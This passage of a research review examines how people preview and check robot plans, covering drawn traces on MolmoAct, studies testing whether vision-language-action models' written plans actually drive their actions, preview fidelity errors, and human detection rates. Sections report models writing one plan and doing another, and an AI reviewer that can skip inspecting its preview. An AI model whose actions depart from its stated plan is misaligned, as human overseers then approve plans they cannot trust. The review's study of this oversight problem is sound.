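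The last factor allows the trace to influence the action, but it also takes the image and the instruction as inputs, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the action follows the trace.

A user who dislikes the trace can use a web page to draw a new one of up to five points on the image. At each step, the software adds the new trace τ to the current image I to give I⁺ = I ⊕ τ, and the model predicts the next action from p(a | I⁺, T). The model can follow drawn traces because its training included 10.5 million examples with the correct trace already on the image. When a user redraws the trace, the model receives it in the input image instead of generating it, and predicts the action without depth tokens.

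Lee and colleagues tested steering with a real robot arm and two bowls, one clean and one dirty. They gave an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bowl", and let the model predict a path to one bowl. They then tried to redirect it to the other bowl, either with a drawn trace or with new instructions from ten participants. They also tried new instructions on π0-FAST, another vision-language-action model. They ran 15 trials of each method. A trial scored 0.5 if the arm moved towards the intended bowl, 0.85 if it grasped the bowl and 1 if it lifted it.

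| Method | Moved towards the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, drawn trace | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 0.75 |
| MolmoAct, new instruction | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.41 |
| π0-FAST, new instruction | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.13 |

The paper's reported success rate of 0.75 is an average of partial scores, and the arm finished the job in fewer than half of the trials. However, drawing worked almost every time as a way to tell the robot which bowl to go for.

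The comparison with language is less clear because the training demonstrations described the bowls as "clean" and "dirty", while many of the participants' requests used other descriptions, such as "pink" or "left". MolmoAct succeeded completely with words only twice, when the requests were "lift up the dirty bowl" and "pick up the bowl that is dirty". The experiment shows that a drawing works better than unfamiliar wording, but the gap might be much smaller with wording used in training.

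Choosing between two bowls is also easier than following a particular route. The mug's route must have the right height and distance from the camera, but a line on a flat image can't specify both. Suppose the camera is level with the desktop and looks straight ahead. A mug 20 cm above the desk and 1 m from the camera, over the keyboard, appears at the same height in the image as a mug 26 cm above the desk and 1.3 m away, behind the screen, because 20/100 = 26/130. One drawn point therefore fits both the dangerous route and the safe one. Lee and colleagues saw a related problem in practice, where the arm often followed the line across the image but moved imprecisely towards or away from the camera. It also couldn't follow drawn traces through more complicated tasks.

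### MolmoAct's successors

MolmoAct2, the direct successor to MolmoAct, has a reasoning version that predicts depth instead of a path before it acts. Fang and colleagues wanted to make the model faster, since earlier models spent most of their time generating intermediate predictions. The new version divides the image into 100 cells and predicts depth again only where the picture has changed. A depth map is less useful to a reviewer than a trace of the path, because it could show that the robot has misjudged the distance to the laptop but not that the robot plans to carry coffee over the laptop.

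Other recent systems still use marks on the image. *AgentMem* (2026) describes a controller that sends a short written subgoal to a vision-language-action model, optionally with points on the image labelled as places to grasp, place or move to. The subgoal "pick up the mug" could come with a point on the handle. The points guide the movement but don't fix its path. A software agent chooses them, though a person could in principle check or move them in the same way.

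| Format | What it can express | What it leaves out | What a person can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step list or behaviour tree | Objects, order, conditions and reasons | Exact clearance, finger placement, the arm's shape and usually speed | Steps, their order, the objects they name and the requirements |
| Points or a line on the camera image | The target, the destination and a rough route across the picture | Distance from the camera, tilt, the elbow, speed and reasons | The position of each point or the whole line |
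| Full trajectory | The position of every joint at every moment, and so clearance, tilt and speed | Reasons, and what to do if a step fails | Waypoints, timing, goals and obstacles, with a new collision check afterwards |

Combining formats fills some of the gaps. With most vision-language-action models, however, only the formats in the first two rows are available before the robot moves, and neither shows clearance well.

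### When the robot writes one thing and does another

With Merlo and colleagues' behaviour tree, the displayed plan necessarily controls the robot, because software converts the plan's words into target positions. Changing "below" to "above", for example, raises the target. A vision-language-action model may have no such link between the displayed plan and the robot's movements.

Suppose the model writes "carry the mug behind the screen", but the internal features that control the movement represent a straight line to the coaster. In most of its training examples, the arm carried objects straight to their destination. The person approves the written step because it is sensible, but the robot doesn't follow it and carries the mug over the keyboard.

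Wu and colleagues describe a model that writes that it needs to pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) may help explain why a model's movements can differ from its written plan. It finds that the part of the model that generates actions relies on features from a narrow set of internal layers, which seem to contain the spatial information for the task already. Marks on the camera image may also be only part of the input. *ManualVLA* (2025) highlights the target on the image for the action module but also passes it guidance through latent features, which a person can't inspect.

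Researchers can test whether a displayed plan drives the movement by changing the plan and keeping everything else the same. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe a strict version of this test for self-driving cars. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to return it to its original course by another path through the network. They point out that agreement between text and movement is weaker evidence, because a model can compute its movement separately from the text and still write a matching description.

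If a person only approves or rejects plans, the written steps need to predict the robot's movement but don't need to cause it. Editing the steps changes the movement only if the robot uses them to generate it.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran an overwriting test on DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes its reasoning before every ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks in a single scene, so that the image alone couldn't reveal the task. When they replaced the object in the instruction, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", success fell by 85.8 percentage points. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model would have written for the right one, which recovered 47.8 points, a little over half of the loss. The written reasoning clearly influenced the arm, but the instruction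 also affected it independently of that text.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a much less encouraging result from the same model. They corrected the model's text as it was generated. This raised the accuracy of its statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%, but the robot's success rate hardly changed across 1,509 simulated episodes. Doing the same with a driving model did improve the car's behaviour. Collisions fell by 30.4% on the 300 clips where the car had originally strayed furthest from the correct path.

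The two results for DeepThinkVLA are compatible. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, only the inserted text named the right object. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was already correct and the cameras could show whether the gripper was holding anything, so the arm probably didn't need the text. Karnik and colleagues also cite Trinh and colleagues' finding that the model's actions respond to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. If so, changing "the white mug" to "the blue mug" might work, but adding "behind the screen" might not.

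A convincing test must therefore cover each kind of content that people can edit in the display. For the mug, researchers could keep the desk and the request the same, change "behind the screen" to "in front of the laptop", and measure whether the arm's path moves accordingly. They should also reword the step without changing its meaning, which should leave the path roughly unchanged, and repeat both changes in many scenes. For MolmoAct, they would need to overwrite the model's predicted trace. The bowl experiment tested lines painted on the image, which reach the action by the other route, so it doesn't show whether the arm follows a predicted trace that a person has approved without changing it.

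## Whether the robot does what the preview showed

Fidelity is how closely the robot's actions match the preview, in both the arm's motion and the result. For example, an arm moving a mug to a coaster can follow the previewed path exactly but drop the mug on the way.

Fidelity can fail in four ways, and a person would have to look somewhere different to notice each one.

| Failure | Example with the mug | What could reveal it |
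|---|---|---|
| The picture is misaligned | The headset draws the arm 3 cm too far from the laptop, so a route that scrapes the screen seems to clear it | Comparing the virtual arm with the real one before it moves |
| The robot has misperceived the scene | The robot's camera misses the laptop, so the planner sends the mug straight through it | Comparing the plan with the real desk |
| The scene changes after approval | A colleague slides the laptop into the mug's path while the person takes off the headset | Looking at the desk again just before the arm starts |
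| The controller departs from the plan | The mug's handle catches on the charging cable and the mug tips | Watching or measuring the motion itself |

These errors add up. Suppose a headset shows the virtual mug passing the real laptop at a distance D. In the worst case, the true distance is

D − a − s − k,

where a is the misalignment of the picture at that point, s is how far the laptop has moved since the preview, and k is how far the arm strays from its path. If the mug appears to clear the screen by 30 mm, the picture is off by 8 mm and the arm strays by 10 mm, the real gap could be as small as 12 mm. On a monitor that draws only the robot's own model of the desk, the error in the robot's estimate of the laptop's position takes the place of a. That error has no upper limit, because the robot may not have detected the laptop at all.

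### When the picture is wrong

A misaligned preview can make a safe route look dangerous or hide a collision. Errors large enough to matter occur even in careful work. *Setup-Invariant Augmented Reality for Teaching by Demonstration with Surgical Robots* (2025) reports an average registration error of about 8 mm and 5°.

Misalignment is easy to check for if the preview starts from the arm's current position, because the virtual arm should then cover the real one before either moves. The check is less reliable further away, since the offset caused by an angular error grows with distance.

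The software that replays the plan can also distort it. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues convert each plan to about 30 frames a second by calculating the arm's position between the planner's stored points. When the plan included the joints' velocities, the typical error was about 0.00003°. Without velocities, and with widely spaced points, it rose to 0.85°. At the base of an arm reaching out 850 mm, that error would move the gripper by about 13 mm. Speeds could also be wrong even when positions closely agreed, so a preview could show the mug's route accurately without showing a jerk that spills the coffee.

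### When the robot has misperceived the scene

If the robot's camera misses the laptop, the planner treats that part of the desk as empty. A screen that draws only the robot's model also shows it as empty, so the person checks the plan using a picture that contains the same mistake. In the formula for the expected gain from a preview, f is zero for these faults.

A person can catch the robot's misperceptions more easily when the display lays the plan over the real desk. If the robot has missed the laptop, the person can see the virtual mug pass through it. The overlay only reveals visible errors, so it won't show that the robot has underestimated the weight of a full mug. Someone who assumes that the robot can see everything they can may also never check whether it has found the laptop. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) points out that displays of a robot's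 plans and perceptions don't directly address how people understand the limits of its field of view.

### Correcting the scene before the path

A virtual-reality headset hides the real desk, so developers have to recreate it using cameras. In *What you see is (not) what you get*, the virtual scene contains only what the robot has detected. The headset receives each object's type, location and estimated size, then draws a ready-made model of that type. A virtual mug therefore looks like a perfect mug even when the robot had a poor view of the real one.

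To check the scene, the user can project the image from a fixed camera onto the virtual table. If a laptop appears in the image with no virtual laptop over it, the robot has missed it. The user can then move the arm to give its gripper camera another view of the desk, or choose a virtual laptop from a menu and place it over the one in the image. The planner avoids the added object from then on.

The user asks for a motion only after this, then watches the virtual robot perform it and moves waypoints if necessary. This order makes sense because dragging one path around a laptop that is missing from the model doesn't add the laptop to the model. Once the laptop is in the model, the planner can keep the elbow away from it as well as the mug.

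Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Happily Error After*, tested this kind of scene correction with 56 people. A toy hammer, screwdriver and banana lay on a table in front of a robot arm, and the researchers made the robot miss one of them in every trial. Participants had to work out which object was missing, add it to the virtual scene and tell the virtual robot to pick it up. They then sent the same motion to the real robot. Everyone did this four times in a virtual-reality headset and four times with a monitor, keyboard and mouse. The order was random, and the first trial with each device was practice.

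In the practice trial, people took an average of 81 seconds to add the missing object in the headset and 35 seconds on the monitor. Over the next three trials they got faster in the headset but not on the monitor, and the time to add the object did not differ overall between the two devices. After adding the object, people told the virtual robot to pick it up sooner in the headset than on the monitor, mainly if they had used the monitor first. Most participants found the headset easier and more useful and would rather use it again, though some expected discomfort or headaches from longer use.

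People didn't place the virtual object more accurately with the headset than with the monitor. In the practice trial, their average error was 5 cm with the headset and 4 cm with the monitor. These figures are rough because they measure the distance from the centre of the virtual object to the centre of a box around the real one. Even so, an error of a few centimetres could undo the benefit of adding a virtual laptop if the mug has to pass close to the real one.

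The study shows that people can correct a missing object when every trial has one and there are only three objects to check. It doesn't show how often they would notice a missing object on a cluttered desk, with a robot that is nearly always right. Many participants also moved objects that the robot had already detected. Wozniak and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to tell what counted as an error because the virtual objects didn't look exactly like the real ones.

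### A handover with a deliberate error

Newbury and colleagues tested more directly whether people can use a preview to spot misperception. In their handover study, 16 people gave a cube to the robot with the display on and off, and with both an accurate and a deliberately wrong estimate of the cube's position. Participants wore the headset even when it showed nothing, so wearing it can't explain the differences between having the display on and off.

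The arm went to the wrong place, as the headset had shown it would. The preview was accurate about the motion but wrong about the cube, and people could see the mismatch.

When the estimate was wrong, four handovers failed with the display and ten without it, but with fewer than 60 attempts in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. The ratings are stronger evidence. Across correct and wrong estimates, the display raised trust from 3.1 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, predictability from 3.6 to 4.5 and the feeling of safety from 3.8 to 4.3. It also slightly reduced mental load. It improved the feeling of safety and the smoothness of the interaction more when the estimate was wrong.

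The researchers also noticed that, with the display, people quickly moved the cube to where the gripper was going and then kept still. Without it, they kept adjusting their position as the arm approached.

Everyone worked with the accurate estimate first, so they had some practice before the errors began. This shouldn't bias the comparison between display and no display, because the researchers varied the order of those two conditions. A bigger limitation is that people holding a cube already know where it is and are paying attention to it, whereas someone reviewing the mug's route has to think of checking the laptop.

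### When the scene changes after approval

A person approves a plan for the desk as it was when they looked at it. Suppose people move something on the desk once every ten minutes on average, at random times. If a minute passes between the preview and the start of the motion, the chance that something has moved is 1 − e^(−1/10), or about 10%.

*Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly a fixed plan copes with such changes. In simulation, the researchers moved the object the robot had to pick up while the robot was working. They then repeated the trials with software that located the object again during the motion and after a failure, without changing the steps of the plan.

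| Distance the object moved | Successes with no recovery | Successes when the robot located the object again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 117 of 150 | 123 of 150 |
| 2 cm | 87 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| 5 cm | 14 of 150 | 84 of 150 |
| 10 cm | 3 of 150 | 90 of 150 |

The approach also worked on a real robot arm, which succeeded in 38 of 40 trials when people moved objects by hand during four simple tasks.

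A robot that keeps the approved steps may still change its path. If a colleague moves the coaster after someone approves the written step "put the mug on the coaster", the approval still makes sense. But if the person approved a particular route behind the laptop, the robot now needs a different one, which nobody has seen and which may cross the keyboard. Locating objects again can also introduce errors. In two of the ten simulated tasks, almost every trial with a 10 cm shift failed because the software mistook a similar object for the target.

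As a compromise, the robot could compare the desk with the approved scene just before its arm starts, and ask the person to approve the plan again if anything near the route has moved.

### When the controller departs from the plan

Some controllers are designed to change the path. *A High-Fidelity Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation Framework for Human-Centered Augmented Reality Evaluation* (2026) describes an arm that copies a person's movements through a safety filter that limits acceleration. When people traced a square, the arm rounded off the corners. If a preview shows the mug making a sharp turn behind the laptop's screen, a filter like this could make the real mug cut the corner and hit the screen's edge. Showing the filtered path in the preview would solve this problem.

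Replanning can change much more. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), the robot works while the planner revises the plan. The new steps replace those the robot hasn't started, and the current operation normally continues. This saves time, but a person who approved the original plan hasn't approved the new steps.

A display can at least make the change visible. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a display that draws two routes for a mobile robot, a green one that the software calculates once and a blue one that it keeps recalculating to avoid obstacles. A gap between the lines shows that the robot is leaving its original route, although by then the person is monitoring the motion rather than previewing it.

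Vision-language-action models can depart from a written plan even when the robot has touched nothing and has not replanned. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by generating up to ten possible movements for each written step and simulating them. A second AI model compares the final simulated image with the step, and the robot performs the first movement that passes this check. With unfamiliar backgrounds and camera angles, this raised the success rate to 45%, over 17 percentage points above the next-best method. The experiments were simulated, and copies of the same simulator predicted the result of each movement, so predictions about a real desk would be less accurate.

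### Auriga and exact replay

Auriga, a system for controlling simulated robots, follows the approved path without adapting it. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both proposes the actions and reviews the preview (StellarEdge AI, *Auriga Technical Report*, 2026).

The model describes a whole sequence, such as approaching a mug, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it and letting go. Auriga's software turns the sequence into a trajectory and draws the gripper's path and the arm's poses on the camera image. It adds the time each part would take and the estimated clearance from any obstacles the model listed. If the software can't plan every part, the robot does nothing. The model normally inspects the preview before accepting it, but it can skip this step. The software then replays the accepted trajectory without replanning.

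After each movement in the sequence, the software compares the gripper's position and angle with the preview. By default, it allows a difference of 10 mm and 0.15 radians, or about 9°. If the difference is larger, the arm stops and the model receives the measured error, a list of the parts that didn't run and new camera images. The simulated arm follows its path closely in free space, so StellarEdge AI treats a large deviation as a sign of contact. In one run, the robot's wrist hit the flap of a box and stopped 8.2 cm from its target height. The model put down the object it was holding, moved the box back and planned a route that kept the wrist above the flaps.

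This design guarantees that the robot attempts only the motion in the preview, and that it stops if the gripper finishes a movement outside the tolerance. It doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. In another run, the software reported a completed motion although the block had slipped out of the gripper onto the table. The model can therefore add checkpoints, where the arm pauses for a new image. Because the software compares positions at the end of each movement, it could also fail to detect that a mug had pushed the laptop aside, if the mug still arrived within 10 mm of its target.

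Replaying the plan exactly doesn't correct errors in perception either. If the model has the laptop in the wrong place, the arm will follow the previewed path and hit the laptop with the mug, and the software will detect the error only from the collision.

StellarEdge AI tested the preview and the automatic stop by removing each one. Auriga succeeded in 42 of 50 cases with the preview and 36 without it, which suggests that the preview helps. On a different set of 50 cases, it succeeded in 36 with the automatic stop and 34 without it, a difference too small to mean much. Neither test shows whether a human reviewer would do as well as the AI model.

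The main drawback of exact replay is that the robot can't adapt on the way. If a colleague moves the coaster after the arm starts, the robot will carry the mug to the coaster's old position unless it hits something or reaches a checkpoint first.

Auriga's simulation also pauses while the model inspects the plan, so the scene can't change between preview and motion. With a real robot, it could. On one of the two benchmarks, an average run took 18.8 minutes and about 48 calls to the model, or roughly 24 seconds per call. Someone could move a laptop on a real desk in that time, so the software would have to check the scene again before replaying the approved plan.

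## Whether people notice errors in a displayed motion

Even a preview that matches the robot's motion exactly prevents no errors if the person doesn't flag them. If the virtual arm carries the mug over the keyboard and the person approves the plan, the real arm will follow the same path. In the formula for the expected gain from a preview, h is the share of visible faults that the person flags. To measure h, researchers need an experiment in which they know which plans are faulty and the reviewers don't.

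### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty plans that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound plans that they wrongly flag. A high hit rate means little on its own, because someone who flags every plan has a hit rate of 100%. Psychologists therefore combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

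The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A share of 50% gives a z-score of 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

In the model behind the formula, every plan gives the reviewer some impression of danger. These impressions vary around one average for sound plans and a higher average for faulty plans. The reviewer flags any plan that seems more dangerous than a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. A nervous reviewer has a low threshold, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged.

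Suppose a reviewer watches 14 arm motions, of which seven would hit something, and flags six of the colliding motions and two of the safe ones. Then H = 6/7 = 0.86 and F = 2/7 = 0.29, so d′ = 1.07 − (−0.57), or about 1.6. A reviewer who flags motions less readily, and so flags five colliding motions and one safe one, also has a d′ of about 1.6. Someone who flags everything or guesses has a d′ of about 0. A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. One common adjustment adds half a flag to each count and one motion to each total, which gives a perfect reviewer of these 14 motions a d′ of about 3.1.

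### Judging 14 motions in three ways

At Brown University, Rosen and colleagues used these measures in the most direct test of whether people can spot a collision in a preview. They recruited 32 novices aged 20 to 55. On a table in front of a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, they placed blocks that partly hid one another, so nobody could see them all clearly from one place. They recorded 14 arm motions across the table and did not tell the participants that exactly half would hit the blocks.

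Each participant judged all 14 motions three times, in a new random order each time. First they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was going to hit something. Then they judged previews of the motions in a HoloLens headset and on a monitor, while the real arm stood still. Half of them used the headset first and half the monitor.

Both previews used the sparse trail of arm poses that the researchers had chosen over a looping animation. In the headset, the trail appeared over the real table, and people walked around it. On the monitor, it appeared beside a depth camera's scan of the table, and people changed the view with a mouse and keyboard.

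| Measure | Headset preview | Monitor preview | Watching the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of motions judged correctly | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Equivalent number out of 14 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Average time to judge a motion | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Agreement that they could predict collisions accurately (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

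Guessing would get seven of the 14 motions right. The headset was clearly better than both alternatives, but people using it still misjudged about one motion in four.

People did not do significantly better with the monitor than when watching the real arm, either in accuracy (p = 0.065) or in d′ (p = 0.38). The accuracy result is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a larger study might find a small benefit. But the difference was less than one motion in 14, and people felt less able to predict collisions with the monitor than when watching the arm.

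In this experiment, people who watched the real arm with an emergency stop button did only slightly better than chance. This result also matters because a person with a stop button is the usual alternative to a preview.

### Whether the headset saved 38% or 62% of the time

The experiment first appeared at a conference in 2017, where Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, reported that the headset cut the time to judge a motion by 62% compared with the monitor. The journal version of 2019 gives 38%. Both versions print the same average times and the same saving of 7.4 seconds, so the journal is right:

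(19.39 − 11.95) / 19.39 = 0.38

The headset reduced the average time to judge a motion by 38%, from 19.39 seconds at the monitor to 11.95. A 62% cut, the conference figure, would have left 7.4 seconds. The 62% is probably the share of time remaining (11.95 / 19.39 = 0.62), but it could also be the saving divided by the headset's time instead of the monitor's (7.44 / 11.95 = 0.62), since judging a motion took 62% longer at the monitor. Which error occurred can't be determined from the published averages.

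The wrong figure has outlived the correction. Wang and colleagues repeated it in 2024 when they described earlier work on augmented reality and robots.

The conference and journal versions differ in smaller ways that don't affect the conclusions. The d′ for watching the real arm is 0.82 in the conference paper and 0.79 in the journal, and the headset's relative gain in accuracy over the monitor is 16% in one and 15% in the other. In absolute terms, accuracy was ten percentage points higher with the headset (0.76) than with the monitor (0.66).

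### How far the result carries

Rosen and colleagues balanced the order of the headset and the monitor, which makes the comparison between them fair in one important respect. The comparison with the real arm is weaker because everyone watched the real arm first. The previews then showed the same 14 motions, so any practice helped the previews. The researchers checked for an effect of order and found average accuracies of 0.67 and 0.68 in the two groups. But those groups differed only in whether the headset or the monitor came first, so the check doesn't measure what people learned from watching the arm. The headset's lead over the stop button may therefore be too large. The monitor had the same advantage and still didn't clearly win, so its result looks worse.

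However, the blocks hid one another, so the depth camera's scan shown on the monitor probably had gaps where people most needed to see. People might do better with a monitor that showed a complete model of the table. In an experiment by Wozniak and colleagues, people who corrected a robot's virtual scene were about as accurate at a monitor as in a headset.

The headset also had problems that newer hardware might reduce. Its field of view was small, and it drew the virtual arm in front of real blocks even when the arm should have passed behind them, which removed one of the strongest cues to depth. Participants reported that the picture didn't always line up with the real robot. Some of the errors they made with the headset may therefore have come from misalignment rather than inattention, and people would probably do better than 76% with an accurate picture.

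Rosen and colleagues asked people to be quick and accurate and did not penalise mistakes. Someone whose own laptop is on the desk might take longer than 12 seconds and notice more errors. They might also become nervous and flag more plans, including sound ones, which would raise their hit rate without making them better at telling good plans from bad.

The largest gap is that participants looked only for collisions, and knew to look for them. With the mug, they would have been looking for the elbow hitting the lamp or the cup clipping the screen. A route that carries coffee ten centimetres above the keyboard hits nothing, so it would count as a correct plan. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a tilted cup or an abrupt stop, and a still trail of poses doesn't show speed.

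### When faulty plans are rare

Half of the motions in the experiment were faulty, but people would not keep using a robot that got half of its plans wrong. The following illustration combines an invented fault rate with the headset's accuracy. It assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on faulty and sound plans, because Rosen and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 plans, of which 2% are faulty. There are then 20 faulty plans and 980 sound ones. Reviewers who are right 76% of the time on both kinds would

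- catch 0.76 × 20, or about 15 faults,
- miss about 5 faults,
- wrongly flag 0.24 × 980, or about 235 sound plans.

If the robot carries out only the plans that reviewers approve, it performs five faulty motions instead of 20. But only 15 of the 250 flagged plans, or 6%, are faulty. If half the plans were faulty, as in the experiment, 76% of the plans flagged by equally skilled reviewers would be faulty.

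Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when faults are this rare. A person who approves all 1,000 plans without looking is right 98% of the time but catches none of the 20 faults, while the careful reviewer catches 15 of them but is right only 76% of the time.

Reviewers could flag fewer sound plans by raising their threshold, but they would then miss more faults. The next table shows this trade-off at the same sensitivity. Someone who is right 76% of the time on both sound and faulty plans has a d′ of 0.71 − (−0.71), or about 1.41. The experiment's average of 1.79 is higher, partly because it averages each participant's d′, and a few very good reviewers raise that average more than they raise average accuracy.

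| Reviewer with a d′ of 1.41 | Faults caught, of 20 | Faults missed | Sound plans flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at the slightest doubt | 19 | 1 | 580 |
| Equally accurate on both kinds | 15 | 5 | 235 |
| Flags only 5% of sound plans | 8 | 12 | 49 |
| Flags only 2% of sound plans | 5 | 15 | 20 |

None of these rows shows a very good result. To catch 90% of the faults while flagging only 5% of the sound plans, a reviewer would need a d′ of about 2.9, roughly twice the 1.41 used here. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.41 who simply tried to be right as often as possible would do even worse than the rows show. Because there are 49 sound plans for every faulty one, they would flag almost nothing and, on average, catch fewer than one of the 20 faults. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a spill.

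The illustration may also overstate how often people would notice errors. Participants in the experiment saw a collision in every other motion, which gave them a reason to keep looking. A person at a desk might see 50 good plans between faulty ones, and could easily stop checking the robot's elbow.

### Later tests of detection

Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020) looked at a wider range of errors in *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning*. They built a preview for checking a task that someone has taught a robot. It shows a virtual robot in the real room and describes its current action. They tested how well three designs helped 18 people detect errors, comparing augmented reality with an ordinary simulation.

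Gad's (2024) master's thesis, *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, which Diehl supervised, reports a much higher detection rate than Rosen and colleagues found. Participants watched a virtual robot that was supposed to stack a red cube on a blue one. Text named each action before the robot performed it, and coloured slabs marked where the robot had put the cubes. Participants could replay the actions. Seven of the ten previews contained a fault, such as the robot dropping a cube early or putting it in the wrong place, and participants identified the faults 97% of the time.

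Only four people took part, and they made 28 judgements of faulty previews, so 97% amounts to about one miss. The sound previews were also unusually easy to recognise. All three showed the same successful run, and participants had watched a successful run before the test. They could do well by looking for any departure from what they remembered. Someone reviewing a new route for the mug has no correct version to compare it with.

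In the hardest fault in Gad's test, the robot stacked the cubes neatly but in the wrong order, so the result looked like a success. The text described the robot grasping the blue cube while the virtual gripper picked up the red one. Participants had to replay the actions and compare them with the text to be sure of the error. This suggests that a plausible ending can hide a mistake, and that text beside an animation helps people find it. Participants said the replay function helped them, but Gad didn't test a version without it.

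Software can help people spot some errors. In the engine-welding experiment by Hauck and colleagues, people needed another attempt each time they accepted an engine position that didn't work. Coloured spheres marking where the robot could reach cut these mistaken acceptances by about two-thirds and reduced the average task time from 62 seconds to 50. Some of the acceptances were probably guesses, since a wrong answer only meant trying again.

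The spheres helped so much because a computer had already searched for collisions, testing 2.6 million arm positions for each of the engine's 36 positions. Six of the 20 participants never moved the virtual arm when they had the spheres. A robot that knows where the laptop is can likewise calculate how close the mug will come to it, so there is little reason to make a person estimate the gap by eye. The person is more useful for checking whether the robot knows about the laptop and whether they are happy with a collision-free route. In Wozniak and colleagues' experiment, this kind of checking also produced false alarms, as many participants moved objects that the robot had already detected.

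Two experiments from 2026 tested people's awareness of a mobile robot. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that draws a robot's destination, its route, or a virtual copy of the robot with a safety zone around it. The researchers showed 58 people scenes from the app, then asked them to identify the robot's goal, say whether objects would get in its way, and predict which areas would stay safe. The average score of 86.5% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much the display helped, because NYU Tandon mentions no group that answered without it. The score also can't be compared with Rosen and colleagues' 76%, because it combines several kinds of question, some of which may have been easy to guess.

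Qu and colleagues did compare their glasses with a phone, and people with glasses did better only on basic awareness of the robot. The difference was clearest at the first of three stops, where 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. People with glasses also felt that the display distracted them less from their surroundings, but they were no better at answering questions about hazards such as a remote-control car crossing their path. They tended to be more confident that they would notice unexpected changes, though this difference could be due to chance.

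Participants in this experiment were walking and had their own task, so they had less time to look than someone replaying a plan at a desk. But the gap between how aware they felt and how aware they were is relevant to any preview. All of Rosen and colleagues' participants enjoyed the headset most, and almost all said it made the motion easiest to understand. Counting the collisions people miss is a better way to evaluate a preview than collecting such ratings.

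### Wrong grasps

There is less evidence on grasps than on collisions. Three of the seven faults in Gad's test involved grasping: the gripper went to the cubes but never closed, it reached for the red cube in the wrong place, and the plan left out the grasp of the blue cube. The high overall detection rate means that people noticed nearly all of these faults.

These faults are obvious, though, and the display made some of them more so. When the gripper failed to close, the slab that marked the destination stayed white instead of taking on the cube's colour, so people could tell that no cube had arrived even if they hadn't watched the fingers. There is no such cue when a gripper closes a little too high on the mug.

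People may be too generous when they judge these subtler cases. *Robust Robot-assisted Tele-grasping Through Intent-Uncertainty-Aware Planning* (2020) describes software that chooses a grasp while allowing for uncertainty about what the person wants to do with the object. In one example, a grasp on a cup is fine for drinking but poor for handing the cup over, because the fingers hold it without support from the palm. Three of the developers judged which tasks various grasps could serve, and all three appeared to overestimate the number. In signal-detection terms, their threshold for flagging a grasp would be too high, so they would approve grasps that they ought to flag. Three developers are far too few to establish this, and the paper calls for a study with other robots and grasp models.

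Even a careful viewer may miss a bad grasp, because whether a grasp holds depends partly on things that a picture doesn't show. A virtual gripper closed around the mug looks the same whether the mug is empty or full, wet or dry, and whether the fingers press firmly or barely touch. A person who approves a grasp that later slips may have correctly judged everything they could see. A physics simulation that lets the virtual mug slip, like the one Huang and colleagues use for their soft arm, would make the problem visible, provided that its estimates of weight and friction are right.

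## Whether people notice errors in a written plan

People can check only what a written plan states or implies. Suppose a robot plans to carry the mug to the coaster and displays its steps as text. The list could contain three kinds of error, and the reader would have to do something different to notice each one.

A reader can spot a step in the wrong order from the text alone. If the plan puts the mug on the coaster and then picks it up from the other end of the desk, anyone who reads both lines can see the contradiction. A missing step is harder to notice because every line on the screen may be correct, so the reader has to think of a step that isn't there. For example, "Pick up the mug, carry it to the coaster, move the arm back" leaves out releasing the mug, so the arm would carry it away again. To notice other errors, the reader has to see the scene. "Put the mug on the coaster" is a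 sensible step unless someone has left a phone on the coaster, which the text doesn't mention.

### A sausage, a pot lid and a tomato

In *KitchenVLM*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran three faulty plans on a real robot arm with toy food. The steps came from people's written descriptions of cooking videos. The arm tried each plan ten times, and all 30 attempts failed.

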